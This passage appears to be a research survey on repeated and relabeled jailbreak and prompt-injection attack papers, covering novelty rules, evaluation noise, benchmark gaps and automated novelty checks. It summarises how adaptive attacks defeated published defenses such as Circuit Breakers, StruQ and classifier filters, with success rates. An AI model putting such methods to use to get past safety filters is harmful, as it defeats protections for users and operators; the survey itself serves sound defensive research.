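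Conferences also have to decide what to do when similar papers appear close together. Three sets of rules show how much the answer varies:

- **NeurIPS** (2025) generally treated papers that had appeared online since March 1 as contemporaneous, for a deadline in mid-May. Reviewers were not supposed to reject a submission because of such a paper, but the authors still had to cite and discuss it.
- **ICLR** (2024), another machine-learning conference, allowed four months and started the clock at publication in a peer-reviewed venue. It said that authors might be excused for not knowing about work available only as a preprint.
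- **The Association for Computational Linguistics** has used a window of three months that also covers preprints.

Whether a venue's rules count preprints could matter more than how many months they allow. Suppose a group posts a jailbreak as a preprint in January and a conference publishes it in December. If a second group submits the same jailbreak to another conference the following February, it is 13 months behind the preprint but only two months behind the publication. Rules that count from publication would treat the second paper as simultaneous discovery, even though it would be uncited rediscovery by any ordinary standard.

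As a field grows, a fixed window also excuses authors from knowing about more papers. At the average rates in the collection of attack papers, two and a half months covered about 31 papers in early 2024 and about 160 in early 2026. These windows are fair to authors who could not have known about a rival. Under the NeurIPS rules, anything that had influenced a submission counted as prior work, however recent, but only the authors could check whether something had influenced them.

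Preprints make some duplication easier to avoid, because a group can learn about a rival's work months before it reaches a conference. They also let researchers establish priority quickly, which gives them a reason to post early. No study has separated these effects for attack papers. The cluster of jailbreak papers in 2023 is consistent with either effect, since groups posted near-simultaneous results as preprints and later groups could acknowledge them.

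### The appeal of a new name

A rule that rewards originality gives authors a reason to describe a variant as a new class of attack. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), written before most of the attacks discussed here existed, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized machine-learning authors for coining technical terms with flattering everyday meanings, such as "curiosity" for a quantity that a program calculates. They also objected to giving established terms new meanings. "Deconvolution", for example, once meant reversing a mathematical operation called convolution, but deep-learning researchers began using it for a different operation.

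Lipton and Steinhardt also said that many papers fail to identify what causes an improvement. A paper might credit a new component when the gain came from better settings, which would make a renamed method look more original than it is. The reproductions of published jailbreaks show that small details can change success rates considerably. Lipton and Steinhardt's essay gives examples, including some from their own work, but doesn't estimate how common any of these habits are.

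Researchers who publish attacks have a particular incentive to give them memorable names. A short name is easy to put in a table of results, and every later comparison then draws attention to the original paper. Charles Darwin worried about a similar incentive in biology, where the name of the first person to describe a species stayed attached to it. According to Hill and Stein, he thought this put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

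Different groups can also choose the same memorable name for their methods. In October 2023, two groups separately released jailbreak methods called AutoDAN, both named after the DAN persona. One evolved whole prompts by mutating and recombining them, and the other used gradients to build its prompts one token at a time.

It is unknown whether a catchy name increases an attack paper's citations. Comparing named methods with unnamed ones would not settle this, because authors probably put more effort into naming their best work. A better test would show reviewers two versions of the same paper, one presenting the attack as new and giving it a name, the other presenting it as a variant of an existing attack, and compare the originality scores.

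## What repetition costs evaluation and defense

When a group publishes a jailbreak that another group has already described, the group that described it first may lose some of the credit. Repetition may also harm people who build defenses, because they rely on attack papers to decide what to test and to judge how well their systems resist attacks. Researchers may repeat errors that an older field had already learned to avoid, or mistake noise for progress when they compare similar attacks. If many of them study the same few popular attacks, other threats may go untested. Groups may also spend time and money on work that somebody else has done.

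Rediscovery is an obvious possible cause of the harm in each case, but weak evaluation and concentration on popular problems could also cause it. A useful check is whether the harm would remain if every author had found and cited the relevant earlier work.

### Why defenses for image classifiers kept failing

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it has to beat. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, usually written before the defense existed. Suppose a company's filter blocks every message containing the word "ignore". It might stop 95% of a list of old prompt injections, but an attacker who knows about the filter will choose a different word. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle that goes back to Kerckhoffs in 1883.

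Researchers who worked on image classifiers took years to learn this. After the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, they proposed many defenses. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks later got past more than 50 defenses from leading machine-learning conferences. Standard attack methods that already existed when a defense was published were often enough.

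Many of these defenses hid the gradient without removing the weakness. For example, a defense might add randomness that made gradient-following attacks fail, but the attacker could get around this by averaging the gradient over many random runs. If the defense included a step with no usable gradient, the attacker could substitute a similar step that had one. A few such techniques broke most of the defenses.

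Researchers also developed simple checks for faulty tests of defenses. An attack should do better with more computation, and it should always succeed if it can change the image without limit. If a defense survives an attack with no such limit, the test is probably faulty.

Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many of these defenses, discussed one in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A paper at a leading security conference had described a defended classifier with 92% accuracy. When Carlini ran the paper's own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, a sign that the attack was moving in the wrong direction. Carlini reversed it by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%. According to the talk, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years, but the best results on a standard test had barely improved since 2020.

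### The same mistake with language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work: a gradient method, an automatic search, or a language model that learned from its failures. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

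| Kind of defense | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
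| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Static attacks had succeeded much less often, only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% against the first two defenses in the table. The rates for different defenses are not strictly comparable, because the researchers largely followed each original paper's test. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they acknowledge that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks. But they checked the successful attacks by hand, so scoring errors cannot explain the results.

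Nasr and colleagues say they adapted existing ideas to each defense and needed no fundamentally new attack. They argue that the evaluation of language-model defenses had become worse than that of image defenses a decade earlier. At least two of the failures had close precedents. Carlini and a co-author showed in 2017 that an attacker can fool an image classifier and the detector guarding it at the same time, and the language-model filters failed in the same way. Image researchers had also found that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones, and that generating fresh attacks throughout training helps more.

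The results can't show whether the developers knew the older work, though these precedents make the episode look like a case of forgetting. Some developers had tried to test adaptively. Data Sentinel's developers used handmade adaptive attacks as well as GCG, and still reported that their detector missed almost nothing. A developer can cite the relevant papers and still run a weak test, especially since a strong test takes more resources and can only make the defense look worse. Weak evaluation was therefore the immediate cause of the harm, but better knowledge of the older field might have prevented some of it.

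Language models are also harder to test than image classifiers. Carlini said in the talk that a researcher can attack an image defense using the same mathematics that trained the classifier. Carlini could judge an image defense in two days, but thought that nobody could do the same for a language model. No formula measures whether an answer gives dangerous help, and text can change only in discrete steps. Carlini feared that the image episode would repeat in a worse form, with researchers claiming that their defenses worked and nobody able to tell whether they did.

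Schwinn and colleagues gave a similar warning in February 2025. One of them was Stephen Casper, who had earlier accused interpretability researchers of repeating outside work. They pointed out that one of the old checks no longer works. An attacker who may write any text should always beat a language model, but automatic searches are so weak that they often fail even then. They proposed that researchers study narrower problems with clear answers, such as whether an attack can make a model use a slur, and work more on open models. They acknowledged that narrow tests can miss simple attacks that people find by experimenting with real systems.

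They thought outsiders were unlikely to break language-model defenses on the scale seen with image classifiers, because the computation would cost too much. But eight months later, Nasr's group broke 12 such defenses. That group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so cost may still be a barrier for smaller teams.

### Adaptive testing since 2025

Later studies mostly support the finding that static tests make defenses look stronger than they are, but the size of the effect varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the same 12 defenses on two small open models. On one model, the strongest static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. On the other, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static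 one. These gaps are much smaller than those Nasr's group found, perhaps because the models were different or the adaptive attacks were weaker, and a defense that resists one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one.

A static test can also make a defense that does nothing look effective. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, so any defense added to that model would have seemed nearly perfect. Adaptive attacks did much better against all but a few of the defenses. Against DRIFT, they more than doubled the success rate on every model but never raised it above 9%.

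The exceptions may become more common as developers move defenses out of the model and into ordinary software. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets. An automatic attacker made over 20,000 attempts, learning from the replies, and eventually beat every defense that relied on the model to protect the secret. A program that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, although a program can recognize a known secret much more easily than it can recognize harmful advice.

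*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that researchers still test defenses outside the model mostly with static attacks, as they did with earlier defenses shortbefore those failed. There are reasons to expect the newer defenses to hold up better, since fixed rules are harder to fool than a classifier and the developers of some of these systems have published attacks on their own work. Expectations for evaluation have also changed. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), for example, treats adaptive testing as a requirement for any credible claim of safety.

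### Noise that looks like progress

Researchers who publish a variant usually need to show that it beats the original. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) argues that many of the tests used for such comparisons are too noisy to show this. One reason is that most collections of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 examples, and some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 out of 150 requests, its true success rate could plausibly be from 42% to 58%.

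Comparing two attacks adds more uncertainty. If both succeed at a rate of about p, and each faces n separate requests, the difference between them has to exceed roughly

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

to be statistically significant by the usual standard. When p is one half, this is 11 percentage points for 150 requests and 20 points for 50. Testing both attacks on the same requests can reduce the margin, but an improvement of three or four points would often still mean very little.

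A crowd of similar attacks makes lucky results more likely. In the 932-paper collection, the category containing GCG has 27 attacks that their papers presented as new. Suppose that none of them was really better than GCG, and that each had a 2.5% chance of seeming significantly better by luck. The chance that at least one would seem better is

1 − 0.975²⁷ ≈ 50%

This harm comes from many groups working on the same problem with tests that are too small. Citing GCG would not prevent it, so it doesn't depend on rediscovery.

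Small technical choices can affect the measured success rate as much as the attack itself. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one Llama model with several reasonable settings, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system prompt reduced it to 47%. A researcher who runs the old attack with one set of choices and a new variant with another could easily report an improvement that the variant did not cause.

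Scoring is a further problem, because most studies ask another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. When Beyer's group compared two popular judges on more than five million answers, they found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with people's decisions on 6,642 answers and found that the judges did little better than chance. They would do better in ordinary use, because the sample contained only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. But researchers count flagged answers as successful attacks, so mistakes about them directly inflate the results.

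These mistakes favor attacks that make many attempts. One method, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If one in a thousand harmless answers is wrongly flagged as harmful, 1,000 harmless answers will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged answers that people agreed were harmful.

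This study, the one led by Beyer and the February 2025 warning share a co-author, Leo Schwinn, so they are not independent. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team, examined the problem more broadly. It reviewed all 72 papers that met its criteria at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half concerned the security of language models themselves, and the rest used language models for tasks such as finding bugs. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. The counts below include papers where a pitfall was only likely or affected only part of the work.

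| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact version of the model | 62 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data during training | 47 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The authors extend their findings to models they didn't test | 34 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model sees only part of it | 24 |
| Prompt sensitivity | The authors use one prompt throughout, although the wording can change the results | 23 |
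| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 22 |
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks training data from the internet for tampering | 20 |
| Label inaccuracy | A language model labels the data and nobody checks the labels | 15 |
| Model collapse | Training on text written by other models reduces quality | At least 10 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases. The problem is less serious than these figures suggest, because the most common pitfall by far is failing to name the exact version of a model, which makes a result hard to repeat but doesn't make it wrong.

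None of the nine pitfalls concerns novelty, so the study is not direct evidence that repetition does harm. But it does show another way a variant can look better than it is. Evertz and colleagues ran the same 16 attacks against two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the success rate was 4.6% on one and 16.1% on the other. If one paper tested an old attack on the first version, another tested a trivial variant on the second, and both reported the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo", a reader would think the variant had more than tripled the success rate.

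Beyer's group also presents the case against worrying too much. Small tests use few resources and can still detect large effects, such as the rise in MetaSecAlign's failure rate from 2% to 96%. Other areas of machine learning have also advanced quickly despite flawed measurements. The noise matters most when measuring small improvements on known methods.

### Threats that the benchmarks leave out

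Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks into a grid of 24 cells to find out what the public benchmarks miss. The four rows are the attacker's aims: getting harmful answers, hijacking the system or its tools, stealing information, and disrupting the service. The six columns are the kinds of defense the attack has to get past.

They then placed three major benchmarks on the grid. HarmBench's 18 attack methods all aim to elicit harmful answers, and they cover four cells. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test indirect prompt injection against agents, and they cover the same two cells. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells. Three other benchmarks they checked added none.

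Counting the 507 narrow attack categories instead of the cells changes the result completely. The last row comes from the published counts for each cell.

| What counts as covered | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Cells with full or partial coverage | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Cells with full coverage | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Narrow categories in the six cells | 409 of 507 (81%) |
| Narrow categories in the four fully covered cells | 278 of 507 (55%) |

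Iyer and colleagues report the third figure as about 80%, but they argue for the first because counting categories rewards benchmarks for testing what researchers already study most, and an attack can be dangerous even if few people have written about it. This is a fair point, but counting cells has a similar weakness because it weights every cell equally, including five for which the taxonomy lists no attacks. One of those five is among the six that the benchmarks supposedly cover. Neither method measures how often an attack happens in practice or how much damage it does.

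Both methods also count a cell as covered even if a benchmark tests only a few of its attacks. HarmBench's four cells contain 364 narrow categories, far more than its 18 attack methods can test. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many known attacks a defender could test with these benchmarks.

The strongest finding is that none of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service by making it slow or expensive. Merging or splitting cells would not change this. One paper reported making models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, and another reported reducing a service to 1% of its normal capacity. A company could do well on every benchmark in the audit without learning how exposed it is to either attack.

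Concentration on popular problems explains this gap better than rediscovery does. About 84% of the attack mentions in the collection concern getting past safety training. Even if those papers had cited all their predecessors, the benchmarks could still have ignored service disruption. Testing for service disruption is also a practical problem, because a benchmark would have to measure cost and delay, and existing ones mostly score the content of answers or the actions of agents.

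Repetition could make coverage look broader than it is. All eighteen of HarmBench's named methods have the same aim, though a list that long can look like a wide range of threats. Research attention has begun to spread. Attacks on safety training fell from 92% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while attacks that hijack systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%.

### How much work do researchers duplicate?

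None of these studies estimates how much money or how many working hours go into duplicated research on attacks. Economists made an estimate for structural biology by counting repeated protein structures and multiplying by a typical cost. A similar calculation for attacks would require the rate of repetition, which is too uncertain to be of much use.

The closest measurement is of repeated programming work. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt published jailbreaks inside one shared system, the code for 22 of them shrank by 58%, from 22,714 lines to 9,549. Most of the reduction came from removing each paper's own code for running experiments, which research groups had evidently been writing again and again. The reduction is therefore weak evidence about how often the jailbreaks repeat the same ideas.

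Beyer's group points out that if earlier papers used different requests and settings, anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun the old attacks. With its usual settings, GCG needs 256,000 passes through the model for each request, so a test on 100 requests takes 25.6 million. This extra work comes from the lack of common standards and would exist even if nobody reinvented an attack.

Groups can avoid some duplication by talking to each other. According to the contributions list in *The Attacker Moves Second*, two of its authors proposed one of the main ideas, and three others independently suggested something similar. They worked on it together and produced one paper with several kinds of attack, when they might otherwise have published similar ideas separately.

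### When repetition helps

Some repeated work gives defenders information they could not get otherwise. The reproductions by Fang's group are good evidence that most of those attacks were real. Repeated attacks on a defense can also be informative if they use different methods. *Revisiting JBShield* describes an earlier study that completely broke Circuit Breakers by manipulating the numbers inside the model that represent the text. Nasr's group later broke it using text alone, which an ordinary user could do. The second result was more worrying for anyone relying on that defense, even though it was already known to be breakable.

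Old attacks also need retesting because models change. Fang's group ran all 30 of their attacks on ten models, and six never succeeded on GPT-5.1, one of the newest. One of the six was TAP, a 2023 method with a published success rate of 94% against GPT-4o. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that jailbreaks that give the model a persona did worse than the baseline on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and suggests that safety training now targets such personas. A defender could reasonably spend less time on these attacks when protecting similar models.

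Other attacks held up much better. One succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1, although the average for all 30 was 29.5%. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never succeeded and the average was 9%, but one worked 82% of the time. Researchers who tested only one or two old attacks on that model would probably have concluded that it was safe.

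## Proposed remedies: fewer variants, shared names and novelty checks

Old attacks are worth rerunning on new models, but not every slight variation is worth publishing. In a 2025 essay for ICLR Blogposts, a collection from the machine-learning conference ICLR, the security researcher Javier Rando asked colleagues to write far fewer jailbreak papers. Others want common names for attacks, more credit for checking published work, or software that searches for earlier versions of an idea.

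### Fewer variants

Rando compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, where computer vision researchers competed for years to label photographs slightly more accurately. According to Rando, a typical paper modifies a method already known to work on certain models and shows that the new version succeeds 5% more often. Rando thinks this teaches little about why the models fail, and points out that researchers who test defenses still use the original GCG attack instead of its improved successors.

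According to the essay, a jailbreak paper at a major conference should expose a weakness in a system that people claim is robust, or examine a new kind of system, such as an agent. A new fictional scenario or way of encoding a request would not qualify. Neither would a small change that gets an old attack past a patch, because such patches are already known to leave the underlying weakness in place. Of the three tests of sameness, Rando in effect applies the one based on vulnerability. The attacks by Nasr's group on 12 defenses would easily qualify, even though they adapted existing methods, because the developers had reported that the defenses worked.

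Rando suggests learning from research on buffer overflows. A 1996 article, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", explained the attack to a wide audience. Engineers later stopped computers from running stored data as code, and attackers responded with return-oriented programming, which strings together pieces of code that the program already contains. The new technique was worth a research paper because it defeated a real defense, while finding the original flaw in another program usually called for only a bug report.

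Some of Rando's colleagues replied that researchers are bad at judging the impact of their own work and tend to believe that their paper is the one worth writing. Rando agreed, but thought that talking to outsiders early in a project could help. GCG is an example of how hard impact can be to judge, since its search looked like a minor change to AutoPrompt but worked far better. GCG might still have met Rando's rule, since no automatic search could reliably jailbreak a chatbot at the time, but a reviewer would have needed to see the results first.

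Others argued that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepted this too, but wanted those people to work on more promising problems where possible. The argument is a good reason to let students practice on variants, but a weaker reason to publish the variants as new attacks, because students could learn much the same skills by reproducing an old attack.

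The last reply was that systems are becoming more robust. Rando attributed most of the improvement to closed products with many layers of protection, and said people had still broken all of them in some way. Reproductions by Fang's group support both sides, since some published jailbreaks never worked on GPT-5.1 and one nearly always did.

There is no sign yet that researchers have followed the advice. The number of attack papers in the 932-paper collection rose again in early 2026, although nobody has counted how many describe variants.

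### What counts as progress

A rule against minor improvements requires a way to recognize them. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that language models have made this much harder.

An attacker who targets an image classifier usually must stay within a limit, such as changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, so anyone can compare two attacks by running both under the same limit. Jailbreaks have no natural limit, because a model should not give dangerous help no matter what the input looks like. Even asking a model to repeat a harmful text could count as a successful attack, though it reveals no interesting weakness. Rando and colleagues conclude that no universal standard defines which inputs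 are "valid" or "novel".

They find similar problems in five other areas. One is machine unlearning, which originally meant making a model behave as if it had never seen a particular piece of training data. Researchers could check this by training a second model without that piece. With language models, the aim is often to remove a whole topic, such as knowledge useful for bioweapons, while keeping the rest of biology. Two groups that draw the boundary differently can both report success, and their results will not be comparable.

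They advise researchers to say whether a paper is about a real threat or about scientific understanding. Demonstrating a serious threat can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems with clear measures of success.

The second recommendation is hard to reconcile with Rando's complaint about ImageNet, because a narrow problem with a fixed measure is ideal for publishing a series of 5% improvements. Researchers who worked on image classifiers made little progress even with such a measure. But the measure made their lack of progress obvious, while researchers who study jailbreaks can't even agree on whether they are making progress.

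The paper also presents opposing views. Some researchers think the problems look harder only because the field has moved on from toy versions to real threats. Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because an image classifier must avoid calling a cat guacamole but still recognize real guacamole, whereas a chatbot can refuse in every context to explain how to build explosives. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each seem harmless, so a developer would still struggle to define everything the model must refuse.

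### Shared names

A standard vocabulary would make relabeling easier to spot, and three organizations already offer one. NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The nonprofit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalog of techniques attackers use against AI systems. OWASP, a nonprofit that advises on software security, publishes a list of the main risks in applications built on language models.

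OWASP, ATLAS and NIST disagree even on how to classify a user's jailbreak of a chatbot. OWASP's 2025 list treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while ATLAS has separate entries for the two. NIST classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" and reserves "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit the mixing of untrusted text with a developer's instructions. An author who follows one list could therefore use "prompt injection" in a way that contradicts another. The differences are understandable, because OWASP's list is mainly meant to tell developers what to protect against, while ATLAS describes the steps of an attack.

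There seems to be no published count of how many attack papers use any of these terms. Iyer and colleagues found attacks in 863 papers, and a researcher could produce a count by searching those papers for ATLAS's identifiers and each list's distinctive phrases. The 29 names for GCG suggest that authors don't name attacks very consistently, even when an attack has a well-known original name. General lists would not solve that problem, since an entry for "jailbreak" doesn't help readers tell GCG from AutoDAN.

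A more modest rule would let authors choose any name, as long as they state the closest existing attack and what they changed. This would deal with most knowing relabeling and require only one added sentence. It would not prevent uncited rediscovery, because authors who have never heard of the original attack cannot name it.

### Credit for repeating and correcting work

Reviewers who reward novelty give researchers little reason to rerun somebody else's attack under its old name. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has tried to change this since 2018 by inviting people to test published results. In December 2026 it will become an official track at a major conference for the first time, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. The organizers choose from papers that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has already accepted, and they welcome failed replications and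 tests of old results in new settings. A group that tried Footnote on photographs of pages would therefore have somewhere to publish the result without renaming the attack.

The track is too new for anyone to know whether it will reduce relabeling. A place at NeurIPS is a real reward, but researchers who present a new attack can still get into the main program and give the attack a name that later papers will cite.

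In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose another conference track, "Refutations and Critiques", for papers showing that published research is wrong or misleading. They point out that machine-learning conferences have no standard way to attach a correction to a paper, so critics often turn to blogs and social media. Formal critiques may also go unnoticed. One critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples has about 2% as many citations as the paper itself.

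One of the proposal's examples is an alleged rediscovery. A 2023 paper introduced D-Adaptation, which sets the size of a model's training steps automatically, and won an award at ICML. Francesco Orabona replied that the core contribution was already eight years old and that similar methods had stronger guarantees. Orabona also co-wrote the proposal, so the example is not neutral.

Under the proposed rules, reviewers should reject any submission that only challenges attribution. Orabona's critique might be accepted, because it also says that better results existed. Most complaints about a rediscovered jailbreak would be rejected, since the experiments may be sound and only the claim to be first is false. The rule would keep out petty disputes but do little about uncited rediscovery. A short note linked to the original paper would suit these cases better than a full critique, because a reviewer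 would only have to compare two passages and two dates.

Opponents of the track worry that it would attract hostile or trivial attacks on rivals, and some think the main conferences already publish the critiques that matter. Critics can also be wrong. One group said a defense for image classifiers was not robust, then found mistakes in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. To address this, the proposal would give the criticized authors a formal chance to respond. NeurIPS published the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues in its 2025 position paper track, but publication doesn't commit the conference to adopting it.

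People who repeat or check earlier work also need benchmarks whose code runs. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and false statements by models, all released between November 2022 and November 2024. Two researchers independently tried to run the code for each, with a limit of four hours. The paper reports that only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification. That figure understates how often the available code ran, because seven of the 31 papers had no public code. Of the other 24, twelve ran unchanged, nine ran after repairs and three did not run.

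The repairs matter because two groups might fix the same benchmark in different ways and then compare their scores as if they had used the same version. Yet researchers who maintain a benchmark well seem to get little credit for it. Chu and colleagues found no significant link between citations and measures of code quality, but citations per day were strongly correlated with the record of the paper's most prominent author (0.71). Prominent researchers may also design more useful benchmarks, so this correlation doesn't show that people choose benchmarks by fame. Benchmarks with runnable code had more citations than those with no accessible code, but they could not be shown to have more than benchmarks with broken code.

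### How an automated novelty check works

A novelty check searches for earlier versions of an idea. Many AI systems that propose research projects include one, and reviewers could use the same methods on papers. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes a typical example. A language model writes search queries for Semantic Scholar and uses the results to write better queries. It stops after ten rounds or when it has collected 100 papers. It then picks the ten most relevant papers, compares each with the new idea, and discards the idea if it is substantially the same as any of them.

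A novelty check can fail because the search misses the right paper or because the model doesn't recognize the match. To separate these two failures, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as proposals that looked new, then measured how often two models detected the copying.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
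| The proposal and a search tool | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Dividing the second row by the first suggests that the search found the source about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. The researchers allowed only five rounds of searching, so a longer search might do better. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, each missed all 36 copies the researchers tested.

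Searching is probably even harder for attacks on language models, because the earlier version may be in a blog post or an old network security paper that uses completely different terms. The 2013 paragraph that anticipated HotFlip would be particularly hard to find, since it doesn't discuss text.

### Misses and false alarms

A novelty check's rate of false alarms matters as well as the share of copies it catches, because a check that rejected everything would catch every copy. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured missed copies and false alarms for seven existing checks and one of their own, ClaimNov. They disguised each of 95 recent papers in four ways, ranging from only changing the voice to giving the paper a different theoretical starting point. Each check received a disguised paper and a list of up to 20 earlier papers that included the source.

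They measured false alarms by rerunning the checks with the source removed from the list, and by testing 400 AI-generated ideas that were absent from the earlier literature but that later papers had at least partly carried out.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the source removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
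| AI Scientist v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| Si and colleagues' check | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Most of the older checks reject far too much or almost nothing. The rows for AI Scientist v2, ResearchAgent and ScholarEval partly reflect the pass marks that Liu and colleagues had to set for them. The same language model wrote the disguises, generated the ideas and served as the judge, which could have affected the results.

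The check by Si and colleagues comes from the research system that Gupta and Pruthi studied, where it discarded only about 1% of proposals. In this test, it rejected 96% of the ideas it should have passed, probably because Liu's group gave it a newer judge and a ready-made list of closely related papers. A check's error rate in one setup may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform in another.

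ClaimNov compares individual claims instead of whole proposals. It extracts up to four claims from a proposal, finds similar claims in earlier papers, and rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. It converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, sorts them from highest to lowest, and calculates

coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

where e₁ is the best match. A stronger language model then reads the claims and their matches and gives a verdict.

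The formula can make a rediscovered claim look half new. If one forgotten paper contains the whole claim and the other nine matches are irrelevant, the coverage is only about 0.5, although a single precedent is enough to make a claim of priority false. The final judge can correct for this because it receives the matching claim itself. Without that judge, ClaimNov caught 349 of the disguised papers instead of 367.

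Naming the right source matters more for giving credit than the novelty verdict does. Liu's group also tested 160 papers in which a conference reviewer had traced one contribution to an earlier work. ClaimNov ranked that work first for 21% of the papers, while ranking by embedding similarity alone put it first for 37%. Reviewers might find a plain list of similar papers more useful than a sophisticated judgment.

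Because the lists were ready-made, this study also barely tested searching, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If a search finds the source 58% to 77% of the time, a check that recognizes 97% of sources on its list would catch about 56% to 74% of all copies.

The usefulness of a check also depends on how common repetition is. Suppose somebody runs ClaimNov on 1,000 novelty claims and it does as well as it did in the test. If only four of the claims are repeats, the 0.4% rate that Iyer and colleagues detected, it will probably catch all four but also flag about 15 original claims, so only about one flag in five will be right. If 200 are repeats, it will catch about 193 and wrongly flag 12, so 94% of its flags will be right. In either case, someone would still have to read both papers before accusing anybody.

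Language models score novelty too highly when rating it on a scale. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) gave seven models ideas from ICLR submissions, along with the abstracts of related papers, and asked for novelty scores from 1 to 5. No model gave the lowest score to any of the 15 test ideas that reviewers had considered not novel at all. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4, even though their written reasons resembled the reviewers'. The related papers all came from the submissions' own citations, so the test could not include sources that the submissions had missed.

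In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models only what each paper's authors said was new, and also found that the models had a limited understanding of novelty. Recognizing a disguised copy seems much easier than deciding how much novelty is enough.

The result of a novelty check can also depend on how it defines novelty. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) describes a checker that accepts an idea if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differs from that of every paper the checker finds, or if the idea applies known elements to a new domain. Many variants of GCG would pass because they change the search. This rule is sensible for choosing research projects but not useful for deciding whether someone invented an attack.

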